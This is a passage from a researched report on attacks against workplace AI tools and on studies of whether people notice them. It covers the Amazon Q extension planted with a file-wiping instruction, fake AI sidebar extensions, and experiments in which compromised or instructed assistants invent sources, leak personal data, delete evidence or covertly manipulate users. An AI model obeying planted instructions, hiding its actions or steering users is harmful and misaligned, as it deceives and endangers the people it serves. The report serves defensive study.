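Google has since tightened its rules. From August 2026, an extension may collect only the data its stated purpose strictly requires, and developers must tell users if they change how they handle data after installation (Walton, 2026, *Chrome Web Store policy updates*). A company with a reputation to protect may comply, but the rules will not stop a criminal who lies about an extension's purpose.

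### A genuine Amazon tool with planted instructions

An attacker can also alter a real AI tool before its maker releases it. Amazon Q Developer was an AI coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Its extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular program for writing software, had more than 964,000 installs.

AWS developed its Amazon Q extension in public, so anyone could propose a change to its code. According to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025), a hacker did so on 13 July 2025 and gained permission to edit the code directly. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that an automated system held an access code with wider permissions than it needed. The hacker used that access code to add an instruction for the AI assistant to delete the user's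 files and cloud data. AWS's release process automatically included the change in version 1.84.0, which went out to users on 17 July.

No programmer appears to have noticed. The news came out on 23 July because the hacker contacted a journalist. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reports that the hacker wanted to expose Amazon's "security theater". AWS said it had acted on a report from security researchers. AWS (2025) credits a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences with finding the weakness in the automated system, and says its own investigation then showed that someone had already exploited it.

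Users learned what had happened in stages. AWS withdrew version 1.84.0 without a public explanation, according to Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about Amazon's cloud business. On the evening of 23 July, after the press reports, AWS published a notice that described an attempted change to the code and told customers to install version 1.85.0. It told SC Media that the attack had not affected any customer's resources. iTnews' *Code syntax error prevented hacked AWS AI dev extension from running* reports that by 25 July AWS had acknowledged that the harmful code did reach users' computers, but said a syntax error had stopped it from running. AWS now advised customers to remove version 1.84.0.

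Last Week in AWS doubted that AWS could know nobody was harmed, because any record of deleted files would have been on the users' own computers. The syntax error removes much of this doubt. The evidence for the error comes from AWS's own inspection, but the hacker, who wanted to embarrass the company, also said the instruction was designed not to work.

A careful programmer could have checked the publisher, install count and download source and found them all genuine. The only visible difference was the version number, which users could not have recognised as a warning sign until AWS published its notice.

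### What a worker can check

The best place to start is the Extensions page in Chrome or Edge, which lists every installed extension, including any the worker doesn't remember adding. An unfamiliar extension isn't proof of an attack, since the company's IT department or a browser agent may have installed it. But removing an extension that nobody uses does no harm and ends its access, so a future update can't misuse it.

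The **publisher** is worth checking before installing a tool that carries a famous AI product's name. The name on a store page is weak evidence, because Google does not verify it against the real person or company. The extensions in Zargarov's study of investors appeared under names such as Warren Buffett's. Google's "Established Publisher" badge is stronger evidence than "Featured", because Google has verified the publisher's identity. Following a link to the extension from the AI company's own website is safer still. Checking the publisher would probably have shown that the fake sidebars were unofficial, but so are many honest ones. It would not have helped with Urban VPN, whose store page gives a real company name, street address and phone number. An internet search for the company might have helped more, since researchers had already written about BiScience's trade in browsing data.

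**Permissions** show how much harm an extension could do, not whether it is doing any. AITOPIA's sidebar works on any website, so it needs much the same access as the copies did. Ad blockers need broad access too. *Une simple extension peut détourner votre IA et voler vos données* (Loupia, 2026) describes a test in which an extension with an ad blocker's usual permissions took control of the AI assistants in five browsers, including Chrome and Edge. It is more useful to ask whether the feature is worth the access. A tool that counts words doesn't need to read every page its user visits. Chrome also lets users restrict an extension to chosen websites, which would keep it away from their AI conversations.

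**Recall notices** are the most reliable sign of a harmful extension, but they appear only after someone has found the problem. Names are easy to copy, so researchers also publish each harmful extension's ID, a string of 32 letters that appears in the address of its store page. For Amazon Q, the version number served the same purpose. Removal from a store is a useful warning, but the extension may stay on the worker's computer, and other stores may still offer it. Removal also doesn't always mean that data was stolen. In July 2026 Google and Microsoft withdrew ModHeader, which had 1.6 million installs, after researchers found hidden code for collecting browsing history, according to ThaiCERT's *Google and Microsoft Remove ModHeader Extension After Hidden Code Found* (2026). The code was switched off, and there was no evidence that any data had been sent out.

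The clearest sign that the sidebars were fake came when someone removed one and the browser opened a page offering the other. Many honest extensions open a feedback form when removed, but an offer of a near-identical replacement is a reason for suspicion. A worker who installed the replacement would again have had an extension that copied their conversations.

Removing an extension doesn't recover conversations it has already sent. A worker who finds a harmful one on an office computer should note its name, ID and version, tell the IT team, and list any confidential material they discussed with an AI assistant while it was installed. They should also change any password they typed into a chat.

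### What needs an analyst

A worker can't see what an extension sends or where. The fake sidebars encoded the data they copied, uploaded it in short bursts that resembled ordinary browser traffic, and then deleted the saved copies. Koi's researchers had to read Urban VPN's code to learn that it kept collecting conversations even when its "AI protection" feature was switched off.

Once researchers have published an extension's ID and the addresses it contacts, a company's security staff can search for both. Microsoft provides ready-made searches that list every computer with either fake sidebar installed and every connection to the operator's servers. The results can show who was affected and for how long. However, the extensions deleted their saved copies of the conversations, so staff may have to ask each employee what the conversations contained.

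Security staff can also prevent some of these cases by allowing only approved extensions. Urban VPN might well have passed a review before July 2025, so approval has to cover later updates too. An analyst can compare a new version's code with the old version's. Koi dated the start of Urban VPN's collection by finding the first version that contained the collection code.

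## An experiment on whether people notice a compromised assistant

Several of the attacks described so far left a sign that a worker could have seen, such as a summary giving bank details that were not in the original email. These cases cannot show how many workers would notice such a sign, because researchers found many of the flaws before anyone reported being fooled. To measure this, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people ordinary work to do with AI assistants that had already been compromised for the experiment, and asked them afterwards whether anything had seemed wrong.

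The study came out in February 2026. Its participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Nine in ten had a degree, about four in ten worked in IT or another technical job, and half used AI tools every day, so they probably knew more about AI than most office workers. Nobody told them beforehand that the assistants were compromised.

The experiment ran on HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory), a platform that imitates a workplace, with a working mailbox, CVs to download and a complete set of program files. The assistants ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Newer models resist planted instructions better, but a vulnerable assistant suited this experiment because nearly every participant then faced the same attack. In the researchers' trial runs with GPT-4o, the attacks worked 98.9% of the time.

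### Nine tasks and three kinds of warning

Each participant did three of the nine tasks below, which took about 40 minutes including the questionnaires.

| Task | What was compromised | What the assistant did |
|---|---|---|
| Write cover letters | Hidden text in a job advertisement | Used the German spelling of "university" |
| Choose a job candidate | Invisible text in a CV | Exaggerated one candidate's qualifications |
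| Write a medical report | Hidden text in a patient's questionnaire | Reported a dangerously high depression score |
| Assess a programmer's code | A comment in the code | Misjudged the code's quality and security |
| Answer a research question | A web page | Stopped searching and invented its sources |
| Find a software package | A false guide in its document store | Recommended a malicious package |
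| Book an appointment and a flight | Nothing from outside | Put details of heart surgery in the flight booking |
| Answer email | One of the emails | Sent personal details to the attacker, then deleted the evidence |
| Choose transport | The description of a ride-booking tool | Added $10 to a competitor's fare |

Eight of the tasks imitate an attack. In the booking task, the assistant reveals the health details without an attacker, by carrying information over from one job to the next.

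The experiment gave each participant one of three kinds of warning. One was a general notice about risks at the start, much like a cookie banner. Another was a small icon with a caution beside every answer. The strongest was a box that interrupted the work when the assistant produced suspicious output, and participants had to acknowledge it before going on. No group worked without a warning, but only 24% of the people given the notice at the start said they had noticed it, so that group was close to having none.

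### The CV task as a participant met it

Participants first answered questions about how much they trusted AI and how often they checked its work, then watched a short tutorial. In the task, they played a manager who had to choose the best candidate for a job. They had the job description, a set of CVs as ordinary PDF files, and a chat window for the recruitment assistant.

One CV contained instructions on an invisible layer, much like the hidden line in David C's example of a CV-scoring tool. The instructions were to credit the candidate with an excellent education and long experience in mathematics, which the job description listed as a priority. When the participant asked for a recommendation, the assistant ranked this candidate higher because of the hidden text. The answer looked careful because the false reasons matched what the employer wanted, and nothing on the screen showed where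 they came from.

The sign was a claim about the candidate that the visible CV did not support. To find it, the participant had to open the CV and look for the mathematics experience, which is the kind of reading the assistant was meant to save them. Someone who opened the file only to check that it looked professional would have found nothing wrong.

The participant then chose a candidate. The researchers had grouped the tasks in fixed sets, so the same person also wrote cover letters and chose a means of transport.

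The questions afterwards began neutrally. In the sample questionnaire, about the cover letters, participants first report how many letters they read in detail, what they relied on to judge them and how much they trusted them. The main question is whether they noticed anything unusual or questionable, with the options "yes", "no" and "unsure". Anyone who answers "yes" or "unsure" describes what they noticed.

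### How many people noticed

The rate of noticing was 8.6% with the one-time notice, 20.0% with the constant reminder and 25.0% with the interrupting alert. Only 2.7% of answers in the one-time notice group correctly described the attack. About 17.2% of answers in the alert group seem to have done so, although Li and colleagues label this figure inconsistently.

The paper presents 8.6% as a share of people, but it is almost certainly a share of tasks. The alert group had 60 people, and 17.2% of 60 is not a whole number, but 31 of their 180 tasks is 17.2%. The paper also lists 85 people who noticed an attack, so 28% of all participants seem to have noticed something in at least one of their three tasks. That is less bleak than 8.6%, but most people still noticed nothing in any of their tasks.

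The alert helped much more in some tasks than in others.

| Task | Noticed with the one-time notice | Noticed with the interrupting alert | What a check involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover letters | 6.3% | 40% | Reading the letter |
| Research question | 9.8% | 50% | Opening the sources |
| Transport | 7.9% | 15% | Finding the competitor's real fare |
| Email | 9.3% | 15% | Finding out what the assistant had sent and deleted |

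Li and colleagues conclude that an interruption works only when people can easily check what the assistant has done. This is plausible, though a simpler explanation for the email result is that the assistant had deleted the messages that would have given it away. The samples are also small. With 60 people divided among three sets of tasks, about 20 did each task with the alert, so 40% is roughly eight people and 15% is three.

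Participants' confidence in their own ability did not predict how well they did. Before the tasks, about 75% were confident they could spot problems in AI output. The more confident people noticed something in 8.0% of tasks and the less confident in 8.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who said they often double-checked AI output did no better than those who said they rarely did.

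The difference was much larger for trust during the task. People who reported the least trust in the assistant's output noticed something in 23% of tasks, compared with 7% for the rest. The gap was just as wide for people who said the output did not match their expectations. Li and colleagues conclude that an active, questioning attitude protects people. But participants gave these ratings in the same questionnaire that asked whether they had noticed anything. Someone who had seen an odd spelling would probably say that the letter was not what they expected, so noticing may have caused the distrust.

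Trust measured before the tasks is better evidence, but the results are mixed. People who noticed an attack had an average initial trust of 3.68 out of 5, compared with 3.96 for everyone else. A second analysis in the same paper found no link between initial trust and noticing an attack.

### Problems with the figures

All these rates count "unsure" as noticing. A participant may also have answered "yes" because of an ordinary mistake unrelated to the attack. The study describes no task in which the assistant worked properly, so we don't know what share of people would have reported something odd when nothing was wrong. If that share were 5%, more than half of the 8.6% could be false alarms.

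The missing comparison also affects the results for warnings, since an alert that appears during a task could make people answer "unsure" without helping them tell an attack from normal use. The higher rate of correct descriptions suggests that the alert did more than prompt that answer.

The questionnaire may also have raised the rates. In the cover-letter sample, after participants answer the neutral question, they read that an invisible element on a web page caused one letter to contain manipulated content. If the other questionnaires follow the same pattern, participants already knew about one attack when they answered questions about the next.

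Workers can prevent harm from an attack without being able to describe it correctly. Someone who corrected the German spelling without suspecting hidden text would have prevented the harm but still failed a test of describing the attack. Li and colleagues count an attack as successful if people missed it. They measured susceptibility by what participants noticed and could describe, not by whether they chose the wrong candidate or the attacker's preferred ride.

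The researchers say they assigned people at random to groups of 101, 103 and 99, but they report results for groups of 183, 60 and 60 and don't explain the difference. The published percentages fit only the second set of numbers. If something other than chance decided who saw which warning, differences between the people in each group could account for part of the alert's apparent benefit.

The claim that experts do worse is the weakest of the main findings. With every kind of warning, the 119 technical professionals noticed the compromised assistant less often than other participants did. With the one-time notice, they noticed it in 14 of 207 tasks (6.8%), against 33 of 342 (9.6%) for the others, a gap that could easily arise by chance. With the alert, the rates were 22.2% and 26.5%, but only 21 of the professionals saw the alert, and only 29 saw the constant reminder.

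None of the technical professionals who received the one-time notice spotted the malicious software package, compared with 8.1% of the general users. This result comes from an even smaller group. The researchers gave the programming tasks to people with a relevant background, so the "general users" in this comparison were not typical office workers.

### Four studies of other failures

HAT-Lab's design was unusual, but other researchers have also watched people oversee AI tools that go wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) asked programmers to build small features with a coding agent. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) had employees of a large technology company check the work of an agent that looks things up on the web. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed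 people recordings of an agent using websites designed to mislead visitors. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) had people ask an assistant with a hidden aim for advice.

None of the four involved an outsider taking over someone else's assistant, so they are better evidence of how people oversee AI tools than of how people detect attacks.

| Study | Participants | What went wrong | Was there an attacker? |
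|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 303 | Outsiders' text, files or tools misled the assistant | Yes, imitated by the researchers in eight of nine tasks |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 | The agent's code contained errors that the researchers had planted | No |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 12 in each of three studies | The agent made its own mistakes | No |
| Tang and colleagues | 22 | Websites used misleading designs | Only the website, which did not hijack the agent |
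| Smith and colleagues | 488 | The assistant had instructions to steer its users | Whoever gave the assistant its instructions, but no outsider |

### Habits of thought that hide an attack

Li and colleagues identified six habits that made participants miss attacks, based on what participants wrote about the experience. They do not say how many people showed each habit, so the six are best read as plausible explanations. The other studies give firmer evidence for some of them.

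One habit is concentrating so hard on the task that you notice nothing else. A participant who missed the warnings reported being "more focused on solving problems". Tang and colleagues saw something similar when people watched OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites on its own. Each participant did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator doing eight others. They reported no manipulation on the website in 66% of the recordings and 59% of the tasks they did alone. Some had looked only at the product the agent selected. "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones," said one.

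The same people nevertheless fell for fewer tricks when they were watching the agent than when they worked alone. The published table shows that they avoided ten of the sixteen kinds of trick more often, four equally often and two less often, although the text counts fourteen improvements. They did better partly because they stopped the recording when the agent did something they did not expect, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. This protected them even when they had not recognised the trick. Operator was also the most careful of the six agents the researchers had tested, so some of the improvement came from the agent.

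Another habit is checking the wrong thing. One HAT-Lab participant looked at the first few items and trusted the rest when they matched. Dissanayake and colleagues studied this more closely with 36 programmers, who were given 71 pieces of code that passed the automatic checks but contained a hidden fault. They missed the fault in 43.

In 65 of the 71 cases, the programmer did some checking beyond the compulsory test. In 40 cases they examined a risk connected with the requirements, and in 35 of these the result was enough to expose the fault. They recognised the fault in 30 cases. They fixed 28 faults in total, two of them in other ways.

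One task shows why many checks were useless. The agent had to write code that added up a customer's charges and subtracted any refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Entering a charge with an equal refund would have revealed this, because the total should then be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work might not have done so. In the CV task, likewise, the useful check is on the claim that put the candidate first, and confirming the candidate's name and current job would not help.

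Confidence did not help the programmers recognise a poor check. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the fault, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen people caught one hidden fault and missed another. On average, they rated themselves almost a full point more thorough on the task where they caught the fault, and they also spent longer on it. Across the study, programmers took an average of 10.8 minutes when they found the fault and 5.8 when they did not.

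Skill helped as well, which counts against the idea that expertise blinds people. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no difference. Experts may be good at finding faults in the work itself but no better than anyone else at suspecting that somebody has tampered with the tool. The 2023 study by Oh and colleagues, in which security specialists accepted planted code, fits this explanation, but no study has tested it directly.

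People also accept an answer because the steps that led to it look sensible. In the first of their three studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked people to use an agent to find out whether a family would save money by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve answers were wrong. In six cases the agent had estimated the price for one child because it had not found it. Only three people noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

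In the second study, participants judged finished answers with the help of different summaries. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a list of what the task required and what the agent had assumed. The tasks differed between the two designs, so this comparison is only suggestive, but people who accepted wrong answers often said that the process had seemed reasonable. An attacked assistant can also follow a reasonable process. In HAT-Lab's transport task, the assistant added $10 to one of the fares and then compared them sensibly.

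Several of the habits Li and colleagues describe come from good experiences with the assistant. People overlook risks because it is useful, assume that a tool that performs well must also be safe, and check less over time. One teacher used to think AI needed checking two or three times, but decided that "this was just fine". The researchers argue that these habits reinforce one another until people stop judging for themselves. However, each person took part for only about 40 minutes, and the researchers pieced this progression together from different people's comments.

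Dissanayake and colleagues found some evidence that programmers become less careful soon after being shown an error. They sometimes gave programmers code that failed the automatic checks, with a comment pointing out the error. When the next task contained a hidden fault, the programmers caught it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct piece of code came in between, they caught it in only 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. If the effect is real, it would help an attacker who alters one answer and otherwise leaves the assistant working normally.

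### When warnings raise trust and when they help

The remaining habit in the HAT-Lab list is taking the warnings themselves as a sign that someone is looking after your safety, which many participants did. Many people who saw the reminder or the alert and still missed the attack trusted AI more after the experiment than before. One said that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". A worker who reacts this way may check even less the next time.

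People who saw the alert also rated the experience as pleasant, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that users value a useful interruption. But people who missed the attack despite the alert gave the highest rating, 4.59 out of 5, while those who noticed the attack gave 3.96. Every group saw some kind of warning, so the study also cannot separate the effect of warnings on trust from the effect of spending 40 minutes with a helpful assistant.

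More information can have the same effect. For their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that listed each requirement of a task, marked whether the agent had met it, and linked it to the evidence. Twelve people judged answers with and without the display. They found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, from 73% without it to 77% with it. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 3.64 out of 7 without the display and 4.82 with it.

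The marks relied on the agent's own report of its work, so a requirement the agent mistakenly reported as met still got a green tick. A hijacked agent's report could mislead people in the same way.

On-screen notices worked much better in the trial by Smith and colleagues. The 488 participants asked an assistant for advice on a subject such as managing money. The researchers had instructed the assistant to push people towards a harmful choice, such as a risky investment, without revealing its aim. Before and after the conversation, participants rated how true they thought a related statement was, from 0 to 100. Without notices, their ratings moved an average of 15.3 points in the direction the assistant was pushing. With notices, they moved 3.3 points, or 78% less.

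After the assistant's third reply, a message told the participant that the assistant might be manipulative. From then on, a small label marked each reply that used a manipulative tactic. Clicking the label highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic, explained how it might be influencing the reader and described the hidden aim it could serve. The HAT-Lab reminder, by contrast, was the same beside every answer, whether or not anything was wrong.

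The benefit of being specific fits Hossain and colleagues' finding that approval prompts work best when they state an action's consequences. It also fits the HAT-Lab results, where the alert helped most in the tasks that were easiest to check. The comparison is loose because Smith and colleagues measured how much people's beliefs changed, while Li and colleagues measured what people noticed.

People could benefit from the notices without confronting the assistant. Only 4.6% of the messages from participants who saw the notices challenged its motives, and 40.5% simply carried on the conversation. Participants who more often carried on without resistance tended to move further towards the assistant's aim, though this doesn't show that going along with it caused the change.

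Before each reply, the assistant wrote down which tactic it planned to use, and the notices drew on that plan. An attacker would not share the plan, so a real product would have to detect manipulation from the conversation alone. The researchers first tried this with a separate AI program, but it hardly ever agreed with two people who labelled the same 100 replies. The two people agreed only moderately with each other. Every assistant in the trial was manipulative, so the results also can't show how many people would lose trust in an honest assistant after a false warning.

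The HAT-Lab alert appeared when the assistant's output was suspicious, in an experiment where the researchers had planted the attacks. A company that could reliably recognise suspicious output could often block it instead of asking the worker to decide. If detection were unreliable, frequent false alarms would probably teach people to dismiss the alert, as many already do with approval prompts.

Li and colleagues suggest letting people practise on simulated attacks. More than 90% of participants who noticed an attack with the reminder or the alert said they would be more careful in future, but the researchers did not check whether they were more careful back at work.

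## A field trial of training people to spot phishing

Li and colleagues' idea of letting people practise on simulated attacks resembles what many companies already do with email. They send staff fake phishing messages, and anyone who clicks the link sees a page explaining the trick. The industry calls this embedded training. The closest large test of this approach took place at UC San Diego Health, a hospital group in California. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight months of fake phishing campaigns there in 2023, covering 19,789 employees, from nurses and doctors to finance and IT staff.

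### How the trial worked

About once a month, the hospital group sent each employee one fake email. It used ten different emails, and employees received them in different orders. An employee failed the test by clicking the link. Staff knew that these tests took place but not when.

The hospital group randomly divided staff into five groups of roughly 3,950. In one group, people who clicked saw only an error page that didn't mention phishing. In the other four, they saw training, either a page of tips or a set of questions, which covered either phishing in general or the email they had just clicked.

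The untrained group matters because some fake emails are much more convincing than others. In one email, about an Outlook password, 1.8% of people clicked the link, while 30.8% did in another about vacation policy. A company that sends a convincing email in January and an unconvincing one in June will see clicks fall even if nobody has learned anything.

### Trained staff clicked almost as often

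On average, the failure rate in the trained groups was 1.7 percentage points lower than in the untrained group. After adjusting for the type of email and other factors, Ho and colleagues estimated that trained staff were about 9.5% less likely to click. The trial was large enough that chance is unlikely to explain the difference, but the benefit is small. The table shows the failure rates for five of the ten emails.

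| Subject of the fake email | Untrained group | The four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5% to 2.4% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0% to 1.3% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3% to 9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4% to 20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9% to 32.0% |

No type of training did best on every email. By the eighth month, 56% of all staff had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had not clicked on any of the first seven emails.

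The hospital group also requires an online security course every year, much of it about phishing. People who had finished the course in the previous month clicked about as often as people who had finished it more than a year earlier. The trial had no comparison group that had never had to take the course, so this result shows only that taking it recently was no better than taking it long ago.

### Why the effect was small

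Only the staff who clicked saw any training, and in a typical campaign that was about 10%. The 1.7-point difference is an average over whole groups, including people who had not yet seen a training page, so it probably understates the effect on those who had.

Most people who did reach the training barely looked at it. More than half of visits ended within 10 seconds, and over three quarters within a minute. Depending on the type of training, between 37% and 51% of visits lasted zero seconds, although software that blocks scripts may account for some of those. People finished the training in only 24% of visits. They were no less likely to finish on later visits than on their first, so boredom with repeated training doesn't explain the low figure. Ho and colleagues think people treat security as secondary to their work. Training has looked more effective in laboratory studies, but the volunteers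 in those studies had agreed to spend time on it, about 15 minutes in one case.

The type of training may matter too. People who finished a question-and-answer exercise were 19% less likely to click later than people who saw one but didn't finish it, though those who finish may just be more careful. Ho and colleagues doubt this is the whole explanation, because finishing a page of tips brought no such benefit. Their argument is suggestive but not decisive. Answering every question takes more effort than scrolling to a button, so finishing the exercise may select for careful people more than finishing the tips does.

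A lesson after a click may even do some harm. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, studied 17 campaigns of fake emails sent to 19,341 staff at a large US research university between 2016 and 2020. People who clicked in one fake email clicked in the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for people who had not clicked. Much of this gap came from lasting differences between people, but after adjusting for them, Hydari and colleagues still estimated that clicking and seeing the lesson raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. One possible reason is that people learned a click had no consequences.

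The increase largely disappeared when the lesson page explained the emotions or mental shortcuts that the email had exploited, or urged people to report suspicious messages. It was slightly larger when the page marked the warning signs on a copy of the email. These results depend on statistical adjustment, because the university did not assign the different lessons at random.

### The case for training

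Dawkins and Haney (2026), in *Beyond the Click*, call the value of phishing simulations a "hotly-debated topic". Roger Grimes is one of the simulations' firmest defenders. He works for KnowBe4, the company that supplied the hospital group's annual course. In SC Media's *Does cybersecurity awareness training deliver any value?*, he replied that critical studies are limited and never run training at least monthly, as his company recommends. He said that among KnowBe4's customers the share of people who click falls from more than 30% to under 5%.

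Grimes's objection is partly fair. The hospital group tested people about once a month, but most of them received no training in most months. But his own figures have no untrained comparison group, so they can't separate learning from weaker emails or other changes. He also mentions a talk at the Black Hat security conference where about 90% of the audience said by show of hands that training works. He seems to mean the talk by two of the trial's researchers, since the slides for Dameff and Mirian's *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting* (2025) include that question as an audience poll. The show of hands is evidence of what security professionals believe, not of what their staff do. Grimes, who admits his bias, makes a stronger point when he says that technical defences fail too, and that staff see only the phishing emails that got past them.

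*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) supports his view. The study followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 European companies with the same owner through 2024. Anyone who fell for a fake phishing email had to complete a short course before returning to normal work. The success rate of the fake attacks halved within six months. Everyone was subject to the same rule, so there was again no untrained group to compare them with. The emails also varied widely, with success rates from 0% to 36%.

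The evidence on compulsory training is also mixed. According to Ho and colleagues, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) found that neither compulsion nor rewards made embedded training work better. In that study, people who received training did no better than those who received only an email warning of consequences if they failed again. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from being reminded that phishing exists. Interviews with 25 employees also suggested that training may make people overconfident.

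The best support for training comes from three randomised experiments on thousands of students, described in the University of South Florida's *Falling for “fake” phishing* (2025). Some students received a lesson as soon as they clicked. In other groups, everyone received a message explaining the test some days later, whether or not they had clicked. The message to everyone worked better, and students stayed more alert for months. It also avoids the main weakness of the hospital group's training, which reached only people who clicked. The university's announcement doesn't give the size of the improvement. KnowBe4 provided software licences and some funding.

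### What carries over to AI tools

Some attacks on AI tools, like phishing, work only if a person takes a step such as clicking a link that opens Copilot with a request already filled in, installing a fake extension, or calling a number that an AI search tool has supplied. Phishing training could plausibly help with these attacks about as much as it does with email. But the common advice to check where a link leads would mislead people in attacks such as Reprompt and SearchLeak, whose links led to genuine Microsoft addresses.

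Altered summaries and answers are harder to prepare people for than phishing emails. Most workers know that an unrequested email can be fraudulent, but they asked for the assistant's answer themselves. Li and colleagues describe a shift from asking "Is this safe?" to asking "Is this done?" Nearly a third of hospital staff clicked the link in an unrequested email about vacation policy, so people are unlikely to be more suspicious of a summary they asked for.

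A phishing email also usually contains its own warning signs, such as an odd sender, which a training page can point to. Dana saw that something was wrong with the printing invoice only when she compared the summary with the original email. Training for this would have to teach a habit, such as opening the source whenever a summary asks for a payment. That takes time, usually when nothing is wrong, and the hospital staff would not spend a minute on a training page.

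Even perfect training would not help against attacks that leave workers nothing to notice, such as a thief who only reads old conversations, an untriggered backdoor or EchoLeak.

Training could still be worthwhile if it led more people to report problems. Ho and colleagues did not measure reporting, but they cite earlier evidence that a few employees who quickly report a mass phishing email can help protect everyone else. Similarly, a single report of a strange summary could let an IT team find the same hidden text in other mailboxes. In the university data that Hydari and colleagues studied, staff reported only 5.6% of the fake emails. Those who reported one reported the next 43% of the time, compared with 4% for everyone else, so an organisation may depend heavily on a few habitual reporters.

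### Saying you will be careful and being careful

No trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained people to recognise planted instructions, poisoned answers or hijacked agents and then measured what they did. The closest is Li and colleagues' experiment, in which most participants who noticed an attack said they would be more cautious in future. The paper's introduction attributes this result to "deceived users", but the results section attributes it to people who noticed. The difference matters because the people who missed the attacks most need to change.

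Li and colleagues' results are also a reason to doubt such promises. Participants rated the medical report the most dangerous of the nine tasks, with a severity of 4.33 out of 5, but noticed the attack on it only 7.3% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that people recognise risks without acting on them. But participants gave these ratings after the task and may not have thought about the danger while working.

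Research on security training often measures only what people say. *TrainShield* (2026) describes software that gives a short lesson when a risky event occurs. Volunteers who used it for about two weeks gave it average scores between 3.9 and 4.4 out of 5, but these scores are opinions, and the study had no comparison group. In *Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention*, Yeng, Fauzi and colleagues point out that most phishing studies in health care rely on surveys or on assessments made during training.

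Yeng and colleagues measured clicks instead, at a large Norwegian hospital. Before a fake phishing email went out, some staff answered a questionnaire containing a message meant to make them notice conflicts between their beliefs about security and their behaviour. Of the 32 people who saw the message, 14 (44%) clicked, compared with 22 of the 34 (65%) who answered the questionnaire without it. The groups were so small that even this large difference could easily be due to chance. Only 82 of the about 830 people the hospital invited completed the questionnaire.

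Two experiments from April 2026 taught people about AI, though not about attacks. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, participants played the part of a language model in training, to prepare them to resist persuasion by AI. They reported knowing more about AI than a comparison group did, but trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* has better evidence on behaviour. After a short workshop, middle-school pupils judged fewer vaguely worded chatbot requests to be good enough, and asked more follow-up questions, than pupils who did not attend. They were not clearly better overall at telling vague requests from precise ones, so some of the change may have been general caution.

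A trial of training against attacks on AI tools would have to distinguish skill at spotting attacks from general caution. Researchers could train a random half of the participants on a platform like HAT-Lab, then bring everyone back weeks later for unfamiliar tasks, some with a compromised assistant and some with one that worked properly. They could record who opened the source or held back a payment, and how often people did so when nothing was wrong. They would need several different attacks, because a single very easy or very hard one could hide the effect of the training, as the vacation email shows. An employer could run a simpler version by hiding a harmless false request in a test email and counting how many staff check the original before acting on the assistant's summary.

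## Which signs appeared in which cases, and what a worker can check

Training can only teach people particular checks, and no check works against every attack. The table compares the nine cases by how the attack got in, what the worker saw and where the attack left a trace. In the last column, "provider" means the company that makes or runs the AI tool.

| Case | Point of entry | What appeared on screen | Where there was a trace | Who could find it |
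|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | An email to the worker | A normal answer, perhaps with a broken image | Microsoft's records of Copilot's answers and outgoing requests | Only the provider |
| Hidden text in an email | Text the reader can't see | A false alert or request in the summary | The original email, whose visible text doesn't contain it | Worker or IT department |
| Planted memory | A link behind a "Summarize with AI" button | The full request in the chat, and sometimes a notice that the memory had changed | The stored memories, and links in company email | Worker or IT department |
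| Hijacked Comet browser | A comment on a web page | The agent opening the user's mailbox | A reply on Reddit and an email with a sign-in code | Worker |
| False web page | A page in the search results | A confident answer, usually with a link | The linked page, and the real company's website | Worker |
| Poisoned training data | Text in the model's training data | Nothing unusual until the trigger appeared | The training data and the model itself | Only the provider, and not reliably |
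| Stolen sign-in | Malware on the worker's computer | Usually nothing | Lists of sessions, conversations and connected apps | Worker or IT department in some cases, otherwise the provider |
| Fake sidebar extensions | An extension the worker installed | The promised sidebar | The browser's list of extensions, and its network traffic | Worker or IT department, after researchers published the IDs |
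| Altered Amazon Q | An official update | Only a new version number | The extension's code | Worker or IT department, after Amazon's notice |

In four cases, a worker could have found evidence without waiting for an announcement: the altered summary, the planted memory, the hijacked browser and the false web page. A false alert works only if someone reads it, so the attacker has to put it on the worker's screen. Attackers can copy data without showing the worker anything, which is why the tool kept working normally in EchoLeak, the fake sidebars and most stolen sign-ins. The Comet demonstration was also a theft, but the researchers had the agent post the stolen code in public. An attacker who collected the code less openly would have left less evidence.

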